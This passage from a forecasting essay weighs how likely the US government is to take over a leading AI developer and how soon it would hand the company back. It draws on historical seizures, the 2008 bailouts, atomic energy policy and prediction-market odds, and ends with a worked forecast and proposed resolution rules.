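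Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is likely or desirable. She proposes seven safeguards meant to make it safe and let its leaders stop it, including rules for emergency pauses and a board with power to block new training runs. None of them returns the work to private companies after a set time. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had no time limit either, and the government's monopoly on reactors lasted eight years.

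The encryption research is the part of today's AI industry most like atomic energy. VandeHei reports that at least three companies told the government they might be able to break important codes with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work. Such discoveries are dangerous to publish and impossible to take back, which is why Congress kept bomb designs secret. The government also already breaks codes itself, through an agency created for that purpose.

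The match with atomic energy is much weaker for AI in general. The government created the atomic industry and had no owners to deal with, whereas private companies built AI models and sell them around the world. Secrecy would also protect less because rivals in AI are already close. When Anthropic tested the vulnerabilities from the Amazon report, a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could find them too. Congress opened reactors to private companies after the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs.

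A split is therefore more plausible than a state monopoly over the whole field. The government could keep a few capabilities to itself, such as codebreaking and some cyberweapons, while companies continued selling everything else under a license. The nuclear industry has worked that way since 1954. The two parts would need separate forecasts, since a forecaster could correctly predict that the commercial business would stay private but be wrong about the part the government cared about most.

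### Shareholdings and the rescues of 2008 and 2009

During the 2008 financial crisis, the US government took large stakes in failing companies. These cases fall outside the pool because the rescues were unrelated to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and most of the companies agreed under pressure. But they are the best American evidence on how long the government keeps shares.

On July 10, 2009, the Treasury took ownership of about 61 percent of a new company that acquired the main business of the bankrupt General Motors. Barack Obama called the government a reluctant shareholder. The Treasury offered shares to the public in November 2010 and sold its last ones on December 9, 2013, recovering about $10 billion less in total than it had put in. It had sold its stakes in Chrysler by July 2011 and in the insurer AIG by December 2012.

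Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them. On September 6, 2008, their regulator put them into conservatorship, taking over the powers of their directors and shareholders. The Treasury received the right to buy 79.9 percent of their common stock. Both were still in conservatorship at the end of 2025.

| Business | Taken | Returned, or last check | To whom | What stayed |
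|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | July 10, 2009 | Dec. 9, 2013 (1,613 days) | New stockholders; the old ones got almost nothing | Not recorded |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Sept. 6, 2008 | Still held, end of 2025 (at least 17 years) | Nobody yet | Conservatorship |

The government could sell a carmaker's shares whenever investors would buy them, but releasing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac meant deciding who would guarantee most American mortgages, and Congress never agreed on that. The 2008 law also set no date for ending a conservatorship. The two companies became profitable again, and for years nearly all of their profits went to the Treasury, so keeping them cost the government nothing. Their size does not explain the delay, since the government released AIG, which was also enormous.

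The government took stakes in General Motors, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac when they were failing, but the AI developers are not. Trump has described shares as a way for the companies to give something back to the public, and he told his interviewers that the government's 10 percent of Intel, the chipmaker, had made about $60 billion. A government that holds shares for these reasons has no obvious time to sell them, so a stake in an AI developer would resemble those in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac more than the one in General Motors. If political pressure drove a developer toward collapse and the government rescued it, as in jhallard's scenario, General Motors would be the better comparison.

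A 5 percent stake would give the government little say over the company, so selling it would give back little control. The terms attached to the shares matter more than their number. In 2025 the government took a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the president veto some of the company's decisions, and a similar share in an AI developer could outlast any ordinary stake.

Writers on public ownership disagree about whether the government should control AI developers at all. Adam Thierer argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that equity stakes and outright ownership rest on the same mistaken premise, that AI is too important to leave to competition. Officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and he expects innovation to suffer. He prefers broad taxes and rules that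 apply to everyone, and he objects equally to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to own half of the largest AI companies. He points to the history of state control over communications, and the American case fits his argument fairly well. A year of Post Office control raised telephone rates and helped AT&T absorb its competitors, although other causes also contributed.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the government to take the AI companies without paying their owners. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy men, so he cares about who rules the country and has no interest in a return. He thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act for this. But the act no longer contains a general power to seize property, and the Constitution requires compensation, so his plan would need at least a new law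 and would probably end up in the Supreme Court.

France paid owners heavily when it nationalized large industrial groups and banks in 1982, but it still began selling them in 1986, after the right won a parliamentary election. Confiscation without payment could make a reversal more likely, since a later government would face former owners with a strong grievance.

### What would speed up or slow down a return

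When the Army returned a factory to its owner in 1945, it lost the use of the plant, but a government that returned an AI company could keep copies of its models. This makes an early return more likely, because officials could give up the company without losing what they had taken it for. It also makes the return less complete. Keeping a copy is not a power over the company, so under the definitions used here, the owners could have a full reversal while the government went on using their most valuable product. Forecasters should decide beforehand whether a retained copy counts against a full reversal.

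Officials could also pass the copy to a competitor, much as the Navy gave part of York Safe & Lock to Blaw-Knox. jhallard doubts that this would help a competitor as much as extra chips would, since much of the knowledge behind a model exists only in the heads of the people who built it.

An AI developer's staff can leave. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, and many leading researchers are already rich enough to resign on principle. Meta hired top researchers from rivals with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars but still had not caught up with the leaders when jhallard wrote in early 2026. If staff left a seized developer, its value would fall. The government would then have less reason to keep it, just as losses led the British government to give up the coal mines five months early in 1921, but the owners would get back less than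 they had lost.

This applies mainly to the seizure of one company. If the government took over every leading American developer, as it did the railroads, researchers who wanted to stay at the forefront would have to work for the government or go abroad. Many foreign researchers depend on visas, which officials control. The companies are also trying to automate their own research, and jhallard concedes that each success reduces employees' power to resist. If they succeed, the government might do better to wait, because a later takeover would be easier to keep.

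jhallard estimates that a model the government obtained would fall behind the best commercial ones within three months, and that within a year it might trail models hobbyists can run at home. The typical single business in the pool returned to its owners after about five months, by which time a seized model would already be dated. Railroads were still useful after 26 months of government control, but an AI developer that stopped improving its models for that long might have few customers left.

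AI models go out of date quickly, which could shorten or lengthen a seizure, depending on what officials wanted. If they needed one model for one operation, they could take it and leave within weeks. To stay ahead, they would need each new model as it appeared. That would require controlling the people and computers that make the models, with no clear end point.

Past takeovers often ended because the war ended, but the rivalry with China is not a war that a surrender could end. It could last for decades, as the rivalry with the Soviet Union did.

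An agreement between the two countries might be the nearest substitute. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI vice president, has suggested an international body for AI, potentially including China, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites. The Cairo Review describes this as a way to discuss dangerous capabilities before security officials in both countries conclude that only state control is safe, but predicts major political obstacles.

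The same rivalry is also a reason to give companies back quickly, or never to take them. The American lead is months long, and a takeover that disrupted a leading developer for half a year could erase it. China's leaders seem to have reached a similar conclusion about their own companies. They have far more power over private business than Washington does, but The Cairo Review argues that they prefer to steer AI developers through plans, licenses and state contracts, because a takeover could drive away the engineers and weaken the competition that made the companies good. That is one analyst's reading of Chinese policy documents, and an emergency could lead either government to decide differently.

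## Writing and testing the forecast for AI developers

People often merge two separate questions, how likely the government is to take over an AI developer and how likely it is to give the company back. The record of past seizures helps answer only the second. Frankfurter listed the plants that presidents seized but not the thousands they left alone, so nobody can calculate from his list how often takeovers happen.

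### Existing forecasts of a takeover

In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney report on a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The participants estimated the chance that a project led by the US government will build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming someone in the United States builds one by the end of 2035. They each made an estimate, saw the others' estimates under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, talked it over and then estimated again.

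The average answer was 34 percent (28 percent among the forecasters and 40 percent among the experts), and the average 90 percent range ran from 11 to 61 percent. Only 7 of the 34 percentage points involved force (4 for nationalizing a company and 3 for legally compelling one). The rest went to a consortium of developers (14), a willing contractor (9) and a government laboratory (4).

The 4 percent covers only cases in which the government takes over a project midway and finishes it in its own laboratory. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* excludes a seizure made after training ends, which two participants thought was more likely.

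The organizers also showed participants data on 35 past American innovations in five classes. The government had led 23 percent of the past AI projects and 78 percent of the megaprojects, and weighting all five classes equally would give a forecast of 59 percent for the new system. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, but most changed them only a little, so the 34 percent forecast mostly reflects what they believed when they arrived.

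A similar calculation uses Anderson-Samways's separate list of 27.5 important innovations from 1886 to 2023. The US government controlled 7.7 of them, or 28 percent, if control means being able to make at least half of the important decisions about development and use. (The fractions come from projects with several developers.) The share was 35 percent during the world wars and the Cold War and 19 percent in peacetime. It was 38 percent for projects that would cost more than $1 billion today and 24 percent for cheaper ones.

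Critics have objected to the labels. The airplane is labeled free of government control because the Wright brothers had no government ties, but Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the government in the Second World War. Decoding the human genome is also labeled free, although the government started, directed and largely paid for the Human Genome Project. The list also mixes broad fields such as nanotechnology with single experiments on viruses.

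The researcher who calculated the shares replied that the labels are imperfect but reasonable on average, and that they are based on who made the invention at the time. A critic answered that, by this reasoning, AI would not come under government control either, because the inventors of neural networks had little government involvement. The researcher responded that nobody knows which stage of AI development will be decisive, so it makes sense to use cases from a mix of stages.

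That is a fair defense of a rough number, but the number measures who develops new technologies, not how often the government takes them from private owners. One workshop participant pointed out that none of the 35 innovations involved nationalization.

Forecasting websites offer more direct estimates. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) put the chance of the government taking control of any such company or project before 2029 at 20 percent. By June 2026 the estimate was 23 percent, and the number of forecasters had grown from 82 to 111.

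On Kalshi, a real-money market, the price for government "operational control" of a private AI company or project before 2030 was 37 percent on March 18, 2026, according to PredictMarketCap (2026), and 40 percent in June, according to Octagon AI. But traders had exchanged only 419 contracts, and in April the price fell nine points and recovered two days later for no known reason. On Manifold, which uses play money, the probability of control before 2030 was 21 percent in February 2026 in the market *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies*.

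The 17-point gap between Kalshi and Metaculus probably comes more from thin trading and different wording than from Kalshi's deadline being one year later. All these figures predate Trump's statement in September that he would not nationalize the leading AI companies. *Soft nationalization* gives no probability, but argues that federal control will tighten step by step, because an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants is very unlike nuclear research in the 1940s. If that is right, estimates of "control" should rise faster than estimates of seizure.

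### How loose wording goes wrong

Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) showed a 75 percent chance of "soft nationalization" for at least one leading company. The same page listed the 20 percent forecast for government control before 2029. Only three people had made the 75 percent forecast, but the wording must also explain part of the difference. The Manifold version, *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, resolves yes for either "soft" or "hard" nationalization. New oversight rules can count as soft, so a company could be "nationalized" while its owners kept everything.

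Questions that depend on news reports have a different weakness, because a loosely worded report can support the wrong answer. *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* requires credible reports that the government has assumed "ownership or control" of a major laboratory. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export-control letter that arrived on June 12. Prediction Hunt's *Anthropic Equity Stake Odds Drop to 23%* said the US had "seized" the models. Prediction Hunt is a small site for bettors, but if a major newspaper had used the same verb, traders could have argued for a yes even though Anthropic still had its staff, computers and models.

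A detailed definition can also fail. Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?*, which stands at 14 percent with very few traders, counts the power to override the company's leaders on the "deployment of AI models" as control. The government arguably used such a power in June, for 18 days.

A forecast question can also be worded too narrowly. In June 2025, Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) gave a 10 percent chance of a veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. A year later, officials used an export order to take two frontier models off the market, which a strict reader might not count as a formal veto.

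The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic shows that a forecast of reversal can be ambiguous when the government takes more than one action. Days after the announcement, prediction markets put the chance that the supply-chain designation would stick at 28 percent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. But there were two designations, and the courts later found one unlawful and upheld the other.

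Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where zero is perfect. The 28 percent forecast scores a very good 0.08 if "the designation" means the one that fell, but 0.52 if it means the one that survived, which is worse than the 0.25 a 50 percent forecast would score.

### A question that can be settled

A better approach is to write two linked questions. The takeover question is: "Will the US government take possession of a leading AI developer between January 1, 2027, and December 31, 2028?" The return question is: "If it does, will it have given up possession within one year, within three years and within ten years?" The following rules would let a stranger settle both:

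- The developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, the AI divisions of Google, Meta and SpaceX, and any successor that takes over their work.
- The government has possession when a federal official or appointee can direct the company's staff or model development, under an order that does not depend on the owners' consent. A ban on selling or releasing a model does not count, and neither does a contract or a shareholding.
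- Possession starts on the day the official takes charge, not the day the president signs the order.
- Possession ends when the last official gives up that power over every part of the company. A sale to private buyers counts as an end, and a later takeover counts as a new case.
- The evidence is a published order, a court ruling or a company's securities filing. A named panel decides if the order is secret.
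- If there is no takeover, the return question is void.

The void rule keeps forecasters from getting credit for predicting the return of a company that was never seized. Metaculus already does this with some linked questions. When a condition about US limits on computing power turned out to be false, Metaculus annulled the forecast that assumed the condition was true.

The forecast should define the end date as carefully as the start date. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, 2026, but Fable 5 returned to customers on July 1 (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*). That one-day difference could decide a bet on whether a ban will last 18 days, though it matters little in a ten-year forecast.

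A quick way to test the wording is to apply it to events whose outcome is known, as if each had happened to an AI developer:

| Event | Takeover? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| North American Aviation, 1941 | Yes | The owners acquiesced, but the order did not need their consent |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Yes | A federal regulator took over the directors' powers |
| "Golden share" in U.S. Steel, 2025 | No | The president can veto some decisions but does not run the company |
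| Export controls on Anthropic's models, 2026 | No | Nobody from the government directed the staff |
| The court's measures at Nexperia, 2025 | No | A court imposed them at the request of the company's executives |

The return question doesn't cover whether the original owners got the company back or whether the government kept a copy of the models. Owners care about both, so each needs its own question.

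### Weights and rates

The forecast of return starts with weights for how likely a takeover is to resemble each class of past cases. The example gives 0.6 to single businesses, because refusing an order is the most natural route to a seizure under current law. It gives 0.2 to industries taken for reasons other than a strike, which is the wartime case, and 0.2 to atomic energy. The weights are judgments and should assume that a takeover has already happened. A war with China would make a takeover more likely, but it would also make an industry-wide takeover more likely than the seizure of one company.

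The rates are the shares of past cases in which government control had ended by each date.

| Class | Weight | One year | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single businesses | 0.6 | 68.4% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Industries taken for reasons other than a strike | 0.2 | 0% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Atomic energy | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Weighted forecast | 1.0 | 41% | 60% | 76% |

The three-year forecast is 0.6 × 87.5 + 0.2 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 60 percent. Only the single businesses contribute to the one-year forecast.

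The zero rates are too extreme for estimates based on only eight industries and one atomic program. Adding one hypothetical industry that was returned within a year and one that was not raises the one-year rate for the eight industries to 10 percent and the weighted forecast from 41 to 43 percent. The weight on atomic energy affects the forecast far more. In the next table, the other two classes share the remaining weight in the same three-to-one ratio.

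| Weight on atomic energy | One year | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 68% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 60% | 76% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 30% | 51% |

Forecasters who agree on every date in the historical record could still disagree about whether the government will probably give up control of an AI developer within three years, because they may differ on whether officials will treat advanced AI as a weapon to keep. They cannot settle that question from the record of plant seizures.

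The forecast also depends on the rate used for single businesses. Most of those cases involved strikes, but the most likely AI case is an owner who defies the government. The five seizures at S. A. Woods, Montgomery Ward and the Toledo, Peoria and Western are closer to that. The government returned two of the five within a year, three within three years and all five within ten. Using those rates with the original weights lowers the forecast to 24 percent for one year and 44 percent for three, but raises it to 80 percent for ten. Five cases are too few to replace the larger class, but they suggest that 41 percent for the first year is somewhat high.

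The weights should also change as a takeover continues. Government control that lasts more than a year would be normal for an industry or for atomic energy but unusual for a single business. With the original weights and rates, each class would have a weight of about one-third after a year of control. The chance of control ending within the next two years would then be 32 percent, compared with a 60 percent chance, on the first day, of it ending within three years.

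### The chance of control in a given year

The chance that the government controls an AI developer on a particular date is the chance that it has taken one over by then, multiplied by the chance that it has not yet given the company back.

The example uses a 10 percent chance of a takeover in 2027 or 2028. This is lower than Metaculus's 23 percent because the question defined above requires possession, not just "control", and part of the period Metaculus covers has already passed without a takeover. The 10 percent figure is a judgment, so the last row of the table shows the result with 23 percent. For simplicity, the example assumes that any takeover happens on January 1, 2028.

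| Chance of takeover | Weight on atomic energy | Control in January 2029 | Control in January 2031 | Control in January 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 5.4% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 5.9% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 7.9% | 7.0% | 4.9% |
| 23% | 0.2 | 13.6% | 9.2% | 5.4% |

For 2029, the chance of a takeover matters most. Raising it from 10 to 23 percent more than doubles the result, while raising the atomic weight from 0.1 to 0.6 increases it by less than half. For 2038, the atomic weight matters more, because the same change almost triples the result. Somebody planning for the next two years would therefore gain more from studying the politics of a takeover, while somebody planning for the next decade would gain more from studying what would make officials keep the company.

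These figures are too low as estimates of government control in general. They leave out takeovers that begin after 2028 and cases where the government returns a company and then seizes it again, as it did with the coal mines after twenty days.

### Signs that should change the estimate

Once a takeover has happened, its details are better evidence than the starting weights. Secrecy is the strongest sign of long control, as it was for atomic energy. For an AI developer, that would mean an order that classified its training methods or required security clearances for its researchers. The clearances might come before any takeover. Metaculus forecasters gave a 36 percent chance that the government would require them for research leaders at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic before 2028. A takeover with a secrecy order and no end date could justify raising the atomic weight from 0.2 to 0.6, which would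 halve the three-year forecast.

A time limit in the law is a good sign of a timely return only if the officials who hold the company cannot extend it. The U.S. government gave up the soft-coal mines in 1947 on the last day the law allowed. But Germany kept renewing its six-month trusteeship over Rosneft's units, and the American 60-day rule of 1943 left the timing to the president.

Who runs a seized company also matters for how long the government keeps control. Most seized plants kept their managers, but the government put outside operators in charge of S. A. Woods and York Safe & Lock and held both for more than a year. It also installed new officers at Brewster Aeronautical, but left after 32 days. Those officers worked for the company, so they could stay when the officials left. If the government seized an AI developer, a new chief executive would therefore be a weaker sign of long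 control than a government-appointed operator.

The choice of agency also affects the forecast. Participants in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop gave a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led AI project. Handing a developer to the NSA would be a reason to give the atomic energy precedent more weight, but if a secrecy order comes with the handover, a forecaster should not count the two as separate signs.

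Courts help owners mainly when the government's legal authority is weak. The steel companies got their mills back in 55 days because no statute authorized Truman's seizure. Montgomery Ward contested a seizure in court, but an appeals court found it lawful, and the government kept the property until October 1945. A forecaster should therefore first check which law a takeover order cites. If it cites the Selective Service Act after a developer has refused a valid order, a court is unlikely to return the company quickly. If it cites only the president's constitutional powers, the forecaster should raise the estimated chance of a return within one year, but by less if judges defer to classified evidence.

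The form of compensation suggests whether the government plans to return a company to its old owners. The American railroad companies received rent and got their railroads back, whereas the owners of Britain's coal mines received government stock in 1947 and the state kept the mines until 1994. Germany cancelled the old shares in Gazprom's German unit, which left Gazprom nothing to get back. If the government paid rent for an AI developer, that would suggest it planned to return the company to the same owners. If it paid for the shares, that would suggest it would sell the company to somebody else, possibly many years later. If it paid nothing and offered no way to claim payment, the owners would have grounds to sue, but a lawsuit over money would not by itself get the company back.
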